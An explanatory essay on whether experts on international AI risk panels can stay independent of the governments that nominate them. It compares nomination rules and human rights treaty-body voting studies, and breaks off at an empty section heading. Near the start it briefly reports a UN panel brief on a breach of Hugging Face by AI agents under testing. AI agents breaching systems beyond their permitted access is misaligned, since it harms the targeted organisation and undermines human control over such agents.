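# Can experts on international AI risk panels stay independent of the governments that nominate them?

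## The AI panels and what independence from a government means

International AI risk panels are groups of experts who review the research on what advanced AI can do and what harm it may cause, and report their findings to governments. Three are active at the end of 2026: a United Nations panel of 40 scientists, the team behind the International AI Safety Report, and a panel that helps the European Commission enforce the EU's law on AI. Public authorities created all three and help decide who works on them. But the findings are of little use unless readers believe the experts would have written the same thing whatever those authorities wanted.

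### The three panels

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has the broadest remit. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, set it up in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three years. Under its founding resolution, the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel writes one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and thematic briefs as needed. It must keep to the non-military domain. Its reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may assess how well a safeguard works but may not tell governments to adopt it. It also cannot set or enforce rules, according to its *FAQ*. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a first brief in September, on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face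 by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The brief came close to the limits of the mandate. According to the panel's accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, so the states that read the panel's reports also decide whether it will continue to produce them.

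The International AI Safety Report began with the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As host, the UK government commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, and it has agreed to supply the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host (UK government, 2025). The second edition, published in February 2026, covers risks from frontier general-purpose AI, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and makes no policy recommendations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Chair selects the writers, who decide what the report contains. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, so governments' nominees have less direct influence on the text than the writers do.

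The EU scientific panel works closest to regulation. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its rules, and the Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. They can also issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model by simple majority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. The experts cannot demand anything from a company themselves, and the AI Office may refuse their requests for information. Experts apply to join the panel. Member states do not nominate them, though a national authority may vouch for their expertise. They therefore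 most need independence from the Commission, which chooses them, provides their secretariat and pays for the tasks it requests.

### Personal capacity

A delegate to an international meeting speaks for a state, whatever the delegate privately thinks. The ministry writes the delegate's instructions, can change them overnight and can recall a delegate who ignores them. An expert who serves in a personal capacity speaks only for themselves and must not take instructions from any government. This also benefits governments, since they can disown whatever the expert signs.

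Members of the UN AI Panel have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The EU's AI Act imposes much the same duty on the experts who advise the Commission.

It is harder to say whether the Expert Advisory Panel is independent. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules for the report's first edition, calls the panel's members "nominated representatives". The July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages gives Brazil's nominee as a professor at the University of São Paulo and Canada's as Mona Nemer, the country's Chief Science Advisor. Members are also tasked with promoting the findings in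 their own countries. When a chief science advisor comments on a draft, an outsider cannot tell whether the comment reflects the advisor's own scientific judgment or the position of the office.

Even where experts' legal status is clear, it defines their duty but doesn't guarantee how they behave. The United Nations presented its panel members to the press as "independent of any government, company or institution", but Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four of the 40 whose main job is at a large US technology firm. An expert who already knows what the ministry would like can also act on it without being instructed, and so technically meet the duty to be independent.

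### Agents and trustees

Political scientists have two models for the relationship between a state and an expert it has chosen. In the first, the expert is the state's agent. The state delegates a task it lacks the time or skill to do, but keeps its own view of how the result should look and checks whether the expert is departing from it. It can control the expert by requiring reports to the ministry, keeping terms short and holding out the prospect of reappointment.

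In the second model the expert is a trustee. A government that wants other governments to accept a report picks someone with a reputation of their own and leaves the judgement to them, because a finding from a person under its control would persuade no one else. But each government does best if everybody else's experts are trustees and its own is an agent, so governments can easily agree on a general promise of independence and then be tempted to break it.

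States argued over government influence when they negotiated the UN AI Panel. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took part on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries. By Oweke's account, the bloc wanted a larger part in nominations and a loose channel through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke takes a position between the two, arguing that heavy government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility but that complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to the people who must act on them.

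That argument is stronger for letting governments shape a panel's questions than for letting them shape its answers. A government can tell a panel that it needs to know what AI will do to farming or call-centre jobs without having any say in the findings. The argument is weaker still as a case for letting governments steer individual members. Real experts probably mix the two roles, acting as trustees for most of a report and as agents of their governments for a few paragraphs about their own country's exports.

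### Why agreement with a government can have two causes

A hypothetical country, Norland, has one big AI company, which lets anyone download its models. A panel drafts a finding that releasing models this way makes some misuse impossible to undo, and both members from Norland object. Ana has defended open models for fifteen years, and the ministry nominated her because it had read her papers. Ben thinks the finding is right, but he objects because his term ends in the spring and the ministry will decide whether to nominate him again. The panel softens the finding. The two objections look identical in the minutes, so readers can't tell that Ben didn't believe his.

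Ana's case involves a selection effect, because her government looked for someone who already agreed with it. Ben's involves an incentive effect, because he agrees with the government that may reward or punish him. The difference would show if Norland reversed its policy tomorrow, since Ben would change his mind and Ana would not. If someone other than the ministry had made the nominations, Ben would still be worrying about the spring, but Ana might never have joined the panel.

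The remedies differ for the same reason. A non-renewable term at least frees Ben from worrying about reappointment, but it does not address Ana's case. For that, a panel needs someone else to choose its experts, a wider pool of candidates, or enough members who disagree with her, and none of these helps Ben while he still wants something from Norland. Fixing one problem can also make the other worse, because a ministry that cannot reward its expert later has more reason to pick a reliable one at the start.

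Ana has broken no rule, and whether she is a problem depends on what the governments choosing the panel want. Every scientist has views, and forty members with different backers might balance one another if those governments want different things. But when most governments want the same answer, for instance that strict rules are unnecessary, their choices together tilt the panel toward it.

A government can influence an expert's work in five ways. It can choose whom to nominate, and it can offer or withhold reappointment or a good post afterwards. It can provide money, either as the expert's salary at home or as funds for the panel's staff. It can apply direct pressure, from a telephone call to a prosecution. It can also try to change the text by commenting on drafts or, in some bodies, approving them. Nomination produces selection effects, while reappointment, money and pressure produce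 incentive effects. Control of the text requires neither, because a government that can veto a sentence can have it removed or changed even if every expert objects.

### How to measure independence

Researchers cannot observe loyalty directly, so they have to infer it from behavior, most obviously from voting records. Where judges vote by name, a researcher can compare how often a judge sides with her home state with how often her colleagues side with that state in the same cases, using the colleagues' votes as a rough guide to the merits. If she sides with it more often than they do, that is evidence of partiality, but researchers cannot use it to distinguish Ana from Ben.

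To separate the effect of incentives from the effect of selection, researchers need a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes an expert's incentives while the expert stays the same. One good example is a reform that abolishes second terms for judges. If the same judges begin to vote against their governments more often once they can no longer be reappointed, a difference in who was chosen cannot explain the change. Such reforms are rare, and other changes in the same year could also affect how judges vote.

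Interviews can uncover pressure that was never recorded, such as a remark over dinner or a hint about a grant. But experts who gave in have reason to keep quiet about it, and experts like Ana may sincerely report that nobody ever pressured them. Comparing drafts from before and after governments comment is more objective. It shows what changed and sometimes who asked for the change, but it misses anything experts left out because they expected an objection.

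*How independent are independent human rights experts?*, from the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, cites a study in which allies of the United States received kinder reviews from the UN Committee against Torture, whose members all serve in a personal capacity. That is a good reason to doubt that serving in a personal capacity is enough by itself to keep experts independent. A researcher would first have to rule out that the allies simply had better records. Even then, the pattern alone would not show whether states elected sympathetic members or members feared offending a powerful state.

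A consensus report gives readers much less evidence of whether members acted independently. The UN AI Panel's preliminary report expresses a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. It contains no votes or signed reservations. If Norland's two members had weakened a sentence, readers would see only a cautious sentence, which honest scientists also write when the evidence is thin. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to smoothing over disagreement, arguing that the panel's mandate includes documenting it. They want the panel to publish competing positions.

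This vagueness does deprive readers of information, but it also protects an expert who has defied her government, because the ministry cannot prove which lines were hers. Publishing minority positions without names would keep most of that protection, though it would not let anyone check an individual expert's loyalty. The other two panels leave slightly more of a record of disagreement. The rules for the first International AI Safety Report let members of the Expert Advisory Panel record a differing view in a footnote or appendix. The EU scientific panel votes on its alerts, but the European Commission's regulation does not require the secretariat to publish individual votes.

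### The older bodies, and how AI differs

The AI panels are too new to have the records these methods need, so most of the evidence comes from three older kinds of institution. Treaty bodies are UN committees of unpaid experts who monitor whether states keep the human rights treaties they have joined. States nominate their own experts, and all the states that have joined the treaty elect the members. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the assessments, while governments help frame the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries line by line. States nominate or elect the judges of international courts, who may have to rule on cases against their own countries. The statistical evidence is best for these courts because several of them publish how each judge voted.

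Lessons from these bodies carry over to AI only in part, partly because some of the same people serve on several AI panels. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel, and the European Commission lists him as a member of the EU scientific panel. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN AI Panel, and three more of its contributors sit on the EU one. The UN received over 2,600 applications for its 40 seats, but people who know the most advanced models well and do not work for the companies that build them seem to be scarce. That scarcity may make an expert less dependent on any single government, because other panels will still want her. The overlap in membership also makes agreement among the three panels weaker confirmation than it looks.

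The UN AI Panel finished its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years by Oweke's figures. The shorter timetable gives governments fewer chances to interfere, but it gives outside reviewers fewer chances to notice a slant. There is also little research for the panels to draw on. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed an expert commission on frontier AI and expected its main problems to be scarce research and politicisation. These problems make each other worse because, where there are few studies, experts have to fill the gaps with their own judgement, which is what a government selects for when it chooses an expert like Ana.

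Some governments also have a large stake in AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United States strongly objected when the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to appoint the panel, as the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported. Tucker and colleagues treat independence from states and independence from industry as separate questions, which they are in law. But a government may regard an AI company as a national asset, and then an expert's employer can matter as much as their nationality. The UN AI Panel has two American members, but four of its members work mainly for large US technology firms, so counting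 nationalities would miss at least two people with ties to those firms.

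## How members are nominated and chosen

A government that gets a loyal person onto a panel has less need to reward or threaten members later. Its chances of doing so depend on who may nominate candidates, who makes the final choice and how many rivals its candidate faces. States control every stage of selection for the treaty bodies, but for the UN AI Panel they left most of the choice to the UN Secretary-General, after negotiators had considered larger roles for governments over months of talks.

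### How states elect the treaty bodies

States that have joined a human rights treaty may nominate their own nationals as candidates, and nominations begin at least four months before the election, according to *How Treaty Body members are nominated and elected*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights in Geneva. Members must have recognised competence in human rights and high moral character or acknowledged impartiality. Each government decides how to find candidates who meet these requirements.

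Some governments choose their nominees openly. Britain advertises the post in major newspapers, as Valentina Carraro explains in *When states elect the experts*, a Maastricht University summary of her work on the treaty bodies. Other governments are less transparent about how they choose, which sometimes results in a candidate with close ties to the government. The ministry still makes the decision when a post is advertised, but advertising brings in people it had never heard of and makes it more awkward to pass over a strong applicant for a convenient one.

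Critics mention China most readily. It has joined six of the ten treaties and has consistently sponsored candidates who used to work for the government, according to an article by the news site Geneva Solutions, reproduced on the blog page *Posts Tagged ‘treaty bodies’*. Vincent Ploton, who co-wrote a report that the article draws on, thinks governments have reason to care about the committees because the violations they document can lead to commissions of inquiry and even to cases at the International Criminal Court. A government career is only a rough sign of loyalty, though, because a retired diplomat may have fallen out with the ministry and a professor may depend on it for grants.

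Outsiders can rarely check how a government chose its nominee. The *Global Ranking* (2025) from GQUAL, a campaign for more women in international posts, covers 102 international bodies and notes that states rarely track or publish their nomination records. If a state nominates a former ambassador, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it turned down a better-qualified critic. In the United Nations' handbook for treaty-body experts, the High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to make their national nomination process fair, transparent, gender-balanced and competitive, but states don't have to comply.

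The UN human rights office then collects the nominations, each with a CV in a set format. It translates them and sends the list to the diplomatic missions of the states that will vote. ISHR's guide describes no step where the office assesses the candidates or removes weak ones, so that job falls to the voting states.

Once the candidates are listed, governments campaign for votes, and Carraro found that negotiations among states often influence the results. The usual bargain is to trade votes. Suppose that Norland, the hypothetical country from the previous section, wants a seat on one committee and its neighbour wants a seat on another UN body, so each promises to support the other's candidate. The neighbour's diplomats then have no reason to read the CV of Norland's nominee or ask whether she would criticise Norland, even though the election is meant to let other states reject partisan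 candidates. Vote trading doesn't specifically favour partisans, however. A government with many votes and favours to offer can get an excellent scholar elected in the same way as a loyal official.

Campaign groups have tried to give voters another way to judge candidates. GQUAL's *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* describes a public dialogue in which candidates answered questions before the 2026 elections to the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights. An hour of questions makes it hard for candidates to hide that they know little about the treaty, but it is a weaker test of independence, because a candidate who means to protect her government can promise to be independent just as the others do.

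States elect committee members by secret ballot. Each committee has between 10 and 25 members, most of whom serve four years, and half the seats come up for election every two years. For most committees, all the states that have joined the treaty can vote, but only states on the UN's Economic and Social Council elect the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. States should also aim for a spread of regions and legal systems and a balance of men and women. Secrecy lets a state break a promise to vote for a poor candidate without its partner finding out, but it also lets the state keep that promise without its own public finding out.

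An election of this kind can stop a candidate whom most states consider unfit or hostile, at least when there are more candidates than seats. But states can vote only for people whom a government has nominated, and a scholar who has spent years criticising her own government will probably never reach the ballot, even if a hundred other states would have voted for her. The selection effect is therefore strongest before governments submit names to the UN, which is also the stage with the fewest public records.

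### Consensus as a filter

*Electing the Experts* (Carraro, 2019) examines whether committees chosen this way are full of government loyalists. Carraro used an original survey and 40 semi-structured interviews to study both the formal rules and the informal dealings that lead to an appointment. She confirmed that the elections are highly political, but also found that the committees as a whole have a "surprisingly high" level of independent expertise. Most of the people involved considered that level satisfactory, although they saw large differences between individual members.

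Carraro's main explanation is that the committees decide by consensus. A member who wants to soften criticism of a friendly government can't do so if colleagues from other countries object, and most of them have nothing to gain from the change. She concludes that researchers should treat independence as a property of the whole committee, because a committee may stay independent of the states that elected it even when some of its members don't.

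Carraro illustrates this with an incident from 30 October 2018, when the Human Rights Committee adopted its General Comment No. 36, an authoritative interpretation of the right to life. During the adoption, the committee's chair, former Egyptian ambassador Ahmed Fathalla, argued that giving people a free hand to end a pregnancy without a legal reason violates that right. This contradicted parts of the text, and other members protested. The text stayed as it was. Carraro thinks it plausible that the need for consensus had kept Fathalla's view out.

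The incident is weaker evidence about government influence than it may appear, because nobody showed that Fathalla was speaking for Egypt. He may always have held the opinion himself. Consensus excludes opinions that few colleagues share, whatever their source, so it would keep out a lone scientist who was right as well as a ministry's position.

The filter also works only if the partisan members want different things. If three members of an 18-person committee each protect their own government, each needs the agreement of 17 colleagues who mostly don't care about that government's reputation, and will probably fail. But if 12 of the 18 come from governments that dislike the same finding, they can agree to leave it out and call the result a consensus. The Committee against Torture's kinder reviews of US allies are at least compatible with this problem. One member's favouritism would not easily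 have survived 40 rounds of argument with colleagues, but a preference that many members shared could have.

A consensus rule also makes it much easier for one member to keep a sentence out of a report than to get one in. If Ben, the expert who fears for his reappointment, proposes a paragraph praising Norland, his colleagues can refuse it. If he rejects a paragraph that embarrasses Norland, they have to weaken it, drop it or find a way to go ahead without him. This matters a great deal for a panel on AI risk, because a government with a large AI industry is more likely to want a warning removed than praise added. A single objector has less power on the UN AI Panel, whose members do not all have to endorse every point.

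Another reason for caution about Carraro's result is that she measured what people in and around the system think of it. They know the committees well, but they have also invested years in them and can't observe what the same committees would have written with other members. Her interviews are better evidence about reputation, and they clearly show that people regard academics as more objective than members with closer ties to a government, and that the whole system loses credibility when differences between members become visible. One interviewee wanted states to choose on merit "first and foremost" for this reason. A panel can therefore lose credibility by including a member with a government background, even if that member behaves perfectly.

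### How the drafts reduced the role of governments

The states that negotiated the UN AI Panel considered for a while a selection process similar to that of the treaty bodies. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted more say over nominations and richer countries resisted. Successive drafts differed widely on who should choose the members.

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. Their first draft, dated 19 March 2025, would have created two committees, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 people to an Expert Committee, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 to an Advisory Committee. States would thus have filled two thirds of the seats without controlling the work. The Expert Committee would have chosen the research areas, set up the working groups, named their chairs and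 overseen everything the panel published, with the Advisory Committee contributing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, built on this draft and proposed an advisory council of 40 member states alongside the expert committee. One advantage is that states on the council would speak openly for themselves, whereas an expert elected by governments may represent one of them without admitting it.

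The negotiators' revision of 15 May 2025 merged the two committees into one panel of 40, whose members a separate appointment committee of 20 would choose, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). States would have nominated and elected ten of the 20, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. The elections would have taken place in a new assembly of governments, the Plenary on AI, which would also have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. A government could no longer have placed an expert on the panel directly. It would have had to get someone onto the appointment committee and then hope that this person could persuade the rest, about half of whom states had not elected.

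Three weeks later, a new draft removed both the Plenary and the appointment committee. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) dates this draft to 4 June and notes that it had fewer details than the earlier versions. Under it, the UN General Assembly would ask the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names, giving "due consideration" to nominations from both member states and others. The United Nations published a third revision on 24 June, which dropped the word "closed" and added a limit of two members per nationality.

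The final resolution of August 2025 kept the Secretary-General's list but dropped the phrase about other nominations, so only nominations from states now have a claim to due consideration. This is at most a small gain for governments, because the UN General Assembly did not say how much weight such a nomination should carry. Due consideration could mean that a government's candidate is chosen over an equally qualified one, or only that UN officials must read the nomination. Oweke attributes the resolution's vagueness to political expediency, since governments could not agree on more detailed principles.

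The final text also extended the limit of two to affiliations, so no employer can have more than two people on the panel. It excluded employees of the UN system but not employees of national governments. A civil servant, or an adviser who reports to a minister, may sit on the panel if she has the expertise and discloses the connection.

### From 2,600 applicants to one list

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It required even people backed by a government to apply themselves, and the post was unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. Three bodies then reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology; UNESCO, its cultural and scientific agency; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres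 announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026.

This procedure gives any one ministry much less power than a treaty-body election does. Its candidate has to compete with people who applied without needing anyone's permission, including compatriots the ministry would never have chosen. An unqualified favourite is therefore likely to lose, and scholars who have fallen out with their governments can be selected.

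With 65 applicants per seat, the selectors had wide discretion. They could have assembled an equally distinguished panel that was mostly alarmed about advanced AI, or mostly relaxed about it, and still met the published criteria. These require expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, a balance of regions and of men and women, and the inclusion of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups. The criteria don't require a balance of scientific opinion on the questions that divide the field, such as how likely it is that people will lose control of AI systems.

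The selection effect therefore now comes from a few UN offices instead of 193 governments. The United Nations calls their review independent, and these offices have no national AI industry to protect, but they do have their own interests. Oweke reports that UN entities with a role in AI compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and lobby governments to take positions that strengthen them. For that reason, governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. Yet they left the initial screening of candidates to the UN, and one of the three reviewers, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, now also coordinates the panel's secretariat.

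It is hard to tell how much government nominations influenced the selection. The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each expert without mentioning who, if anyone, nominated them. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, was the only one whose state backing was mentioned when the General Assembly appointed the panel. Readers can't tell whether governments nominated five of the 40 members or 35 of them, or whether nominees had better odds than other applicants.

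The biographies show some current ties to the state. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls, and he chairs the country's national commission on AI ethics. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Leslie Teo is a senior director at AI Singapore, a national research programme, and used to be chief economist of GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by China's Zhejiang province. At least five of the 40 members therefore have such ties. A wider definition would also include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, a former member of the French government's commission on generative AI, and everyone who teaches at a public university,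 but it would cover too much of the panel to be informative.

None of the biographies describes a serving diplomat or ministry official. The five posts also differ greatly. A research director at a science agency reports to someone who cares about research, whereas the chair of a government's strategy committee has helped shape the policy that the panel may judge inadequate. That experience may make Matsuo a better panel member, because he knows what governments can do with a finding, but he would have to be unusually detached to criticise a strategy that his own committee had recommended.

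The limit of two members per nationality has kept the membership broad. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each, according to a list published by the IISD (2026), a Canada-based think tank. No government could dominate the panel through its own nationals. But the rule can't prevent several like-minded governments from having two members each, and nationality is a poor guide to an expert's interests. At least ten members have their main job outside the country they are listed under. Hoda Heidari, the member from Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, teaches at Princeton. Iran's government has less power over someone who works in Pennsylvania than over a professor in Tehran, though it may still be able to put pressure on her family.

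Developing countries pressed for a fairer share of the seats and formally got it. But some of the people in those seats have built their careers at universities in North America and Europe and may see AI much as their colleagues there do. Others, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda, work in their home countries.

The limit of two members per affiliation has done little to restrict industry membership. Princeton and ETH Zurich have each reached it, but the four members whose main job is at a large US technology firm work for different companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce), so the rule would have allowed one more from each. A limit of three for the whole sector would require only one of these four members to resign.

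### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly received one name for each of the 40 seats and voted on all of them together. This protected the candidates from the bargaining that surrounds treaty-body elections, because they had no rivals and states could not reject one of them without rejecting the other 39. It also meant that states could not use the vote to object to an individual member.

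The United States asked for a recorded vote on the AI panel, though appointments of this sort are usually made without one. The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly filled two places on the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's independent oversight body, without a vote, and one went to an American.

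The United States objected to the panel's existence, not to the people on the list. Its representative called the panel and the yearly intergovernmental dialogue on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This description of the panel is wrong, since the panel has no power to regulate. But governments do use scientific assessments to justify regulation, and a government that opposes the regulation has reason to oppose the assessment too.

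The US vote against filling the panel's seats may even help its two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, because nobody is likely to accuse them of owing their seats to their government. The vote also shows how much the procedure differs from that of the treaty bodies, where a government that wants nothing to do with a committee can decline to nominate anyone. However, the US government can dismiss the panel's findings as the work of a body it never accepted.

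Ukraine's complaint was about one expert's independence. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, Neznamov. He said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. Neznamov's UN biography confirms the links but describes a narrower job than the complaint suggests, heading the bank's work on human-centred AI. As the bank's head of AI ethics, he may well have the expertise the panel needs, but his employer, the commission he chairs and the government that nominated him are all tied to the same state, so he would risk a good deal by contradicting it.

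The selectors presumably knew this, since Neznamov's positions are public and every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest with the nomination. They judged either that the links were not serious enough to exclude him or that leaving out Russia's nominee would harm the panel more than including him. The UN hasn't said which, so outsiders can't tell whether due consideration for a state's nomination outweighed doubts about the nominee.

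Several governments used the meeting to tell the new members what they expected of them. The European Union, speaking also for Canada, Ukraine and others, called on them to uphold the panel's independence. Britain wanted them to agree on how to write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. China asked them to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries' voices heard. Public requests like these are much less troubling than private ones from a government to its own national, because anyone can compare them with the panel's later reports.

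### Seats that governments fill, and seats that the Commission fills

Each government invited to join the Expert Advisory Panel names its own representative, without an open call, election or other competition. For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the participating countries include Britain, Brazil, Canada and China, but not the United States. The participating organisations include the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

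This procedure excludes almost no one. A ministry can send a professor or its own chief science adviser, and other governments have no say in the choice. Readers at least know that the members are there because governments want their views heard. Without the United States, the report has somewhat less political weight and receives one fewer set of official comments, but American scientists can still write for it.

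It also shows a weakness of any panel whose seats belong to governments. When a government loses interest, its seat stays empty, and nobody else can appoint a suitable person from that country. The UN AI Panel, which used an open call, has two members from the country missing here.

A member state can encourage a friendly expert to apply to the EU scientific panel, but the Commission chooses the members. Most seats are for nationals of EU countries and their closest partners, and there is a limit on how many members can come from any one country. These rules spread the seats across countries without giving governments control of them. The EU's AI Act also requires the experts to be independent of every company that provides AI systems, so the four UN panel members who work for US technology firms could not serve on the EU panel while they keep those jobs.

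The procedure can't stop the Commission's own preferences from influencing which experts it chooses, and those experts may have to contradict the Commission's AI Office. If the Commission wanted to avoid such disagreements, it could favour applicants who seemed unlikely to issue alerts about dangerous models. It could do this without breaking a rule because it would have many qualified people to choose from.

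The EU appoints its climate advisers differently. According to *The Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Boards on Climate Change*, the EU's scientific advisory board on climate change has 15 members, with no more than two from any member state, and they are also chosen through an open selection. But the management board of the European Environment Agency appoints them. The Commission has only a minority of the seats on that board, and most of the others belong to the agency's member countries. The climate experts can therefore assess the Commission's policies without depending on it for their appointment, although their selection depends more on national governments.

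## What voting records show about loyalty to home states

UN expert bodies mostly work by consensus, so few voting records exist. The Human Rights Committee is a partial exception. Its 18 members also decide complaints from individuals who accuse a state of violating their civil or political rights, and a member who disagrees with a decision may attach a separate opinion. These opinions make the committee the best source of statistical evidence about a UN expert body, although international courts and one experiment on arbitrators provide better evidence on some points.

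### The Human Rights Committee's votes

In *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds*, the legal scholar Vera Shikhelman (2025) asked whether members vote differently on a right depending on how well their home state respects it. She reasoned that they might, either because they draw on their own experience of having or lacking the right or because they act as agents who promote their state's understanding of it.

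She collected all 571 decisions from 1997 to 2013 in which the committee ruled on whether a violation had occurred. Before 1997 the committee didn't record which members took part. The decisions contain 8,317 individual votes, and 16.39% of them favoured the state. A vote counts as favouring the state only if the member found no violation at all, so a member who accepted one claim out of five is counted as voting against the state.

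Shikhelman measured the home states' human rights records with an existing dataset that grades each country on short scales. The scale for freedom of speech, for example, runs from 0 to 2, and the one for physical integrity, which covers torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, runs from 0 to 8. She then estimated how much each factor changed the odds of a vote for the state. For each right, she mainly tested whether members from countries that respect it voted differently in cases specifically about that right.

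Mostly they did not. She found no significant effect for political rights, assembly, speech, religion or women's rights. In cases about fair trials and due process, members from countries with independent courts were more likely to side with the state in one analysis and less likely in another, so no conclusion can be drawn. Some of the other results are also weak evidence, because women's rights came up in only about seven of the 571 cases and a three-point scale hides large differences between countries. The lack of an effect is more informative for speech and religion, which had roughly 70 and 100 cases.

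The committee's procedure also hides disagreement. One member prepares a draft decision with the UN secretariat, and colleagues who see a finished text may be inclined to accept it. Nobody wrote a separate opinion in 65.5% of the decisions, and five or more members wrote one in fewer than 4%. Because the deliberations are confidential, the data don't show whether a member agreed from the start or argued for the state before giving way.

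### Rich countries and immigration cases

In every version of the analysis, members from OECD countries were more likely than others to side with the state in immigration and asylum cases. Shikhelman analysed the 774 votes in those cases separately, taking account of how the majority voted and of the accused state's human rights record. Her estimate implies that an OECD member's odds of siding with the state were about 3.6 times a non-OECD member's odds. If a non-OECD member had a 10% chance of voting for the state, an OECD member in the same position would have had a chance of about 29%.

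The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a little under twice the odds to about seven times, and the 774 votes come from only about 53 cases. The gap was smaller when she put all subjects into one model without allowing for the majority's vote. OECD members then had about 2.2 times the odds of siding with the state in immigration cases and about 1.4 times in other cases.

Shikhelman also ran versions that control for each member's identity, in effect comparing members with themselves. In the fullest of these models, the general OECD tendency is no longer statistically significant. That is hard to interpret, because a country seldom joins the OECD during its expert's term, which leaves few changes to compare. The immigration result remains, and it is easier to test this way because the same person votes on immigration and on other subjects. Members from OECD countries become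 more favourable to the state, relative to their colleagues, when someone is fighting a deportation, a pattern that can't be explained by a few members being sceptical of every complaint.

Her example is *Shakeel v. Canada*, from 2013. Canada had refused asylum to a Christian priest from Pakistan because its officials did not believe his account of persecution. A majority of the committee found that deporting him would violate his right to life and his right not to be tortured. Seven members dissented, six of them from OECD states. They argued that the committee should not have found a violation, because he had not shown that Canada's decision was irregular or that its procedure was unreasonable or arbitrary.

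OECD nationals made up just under half of the members in these years, so seven dissenters drawn at random would have included three or four OECD nationals. But Shikhelman picked the case as an illustration, and illustrations are easy to find. She also discusses a complaint about a Spanish law that let only men inherit titles of nobility. The American member, Ruth Wedgwood, criticised the law in a separate opinion. Shikhelman suggests that Wedgwood's gender and her country's record on women's rights may have influenced her, though two men also wrote separate opinions in the case.

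Two earlier studies had similar findings. In *Diversity and Decision-Making in International Judicial Institutions*, Shikhelman (2017) found that members' backgrounds had no significant influence on most issues. The strongest pattern she found was Western members siding with Western states on immigration. This study examines the same committee, so it is not independent confirmation. In *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee*, Shikhelman found some geographical and political voting patterns but concluded that they usually did not change the committee's decision. In *Shakeel*, for instance, the dissenters lost. This fits Carraro's view that a committee can be more independent than its members, and it is more reassuring about the committee's decisions than about the members themselves.

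### The cases members cannot vote on

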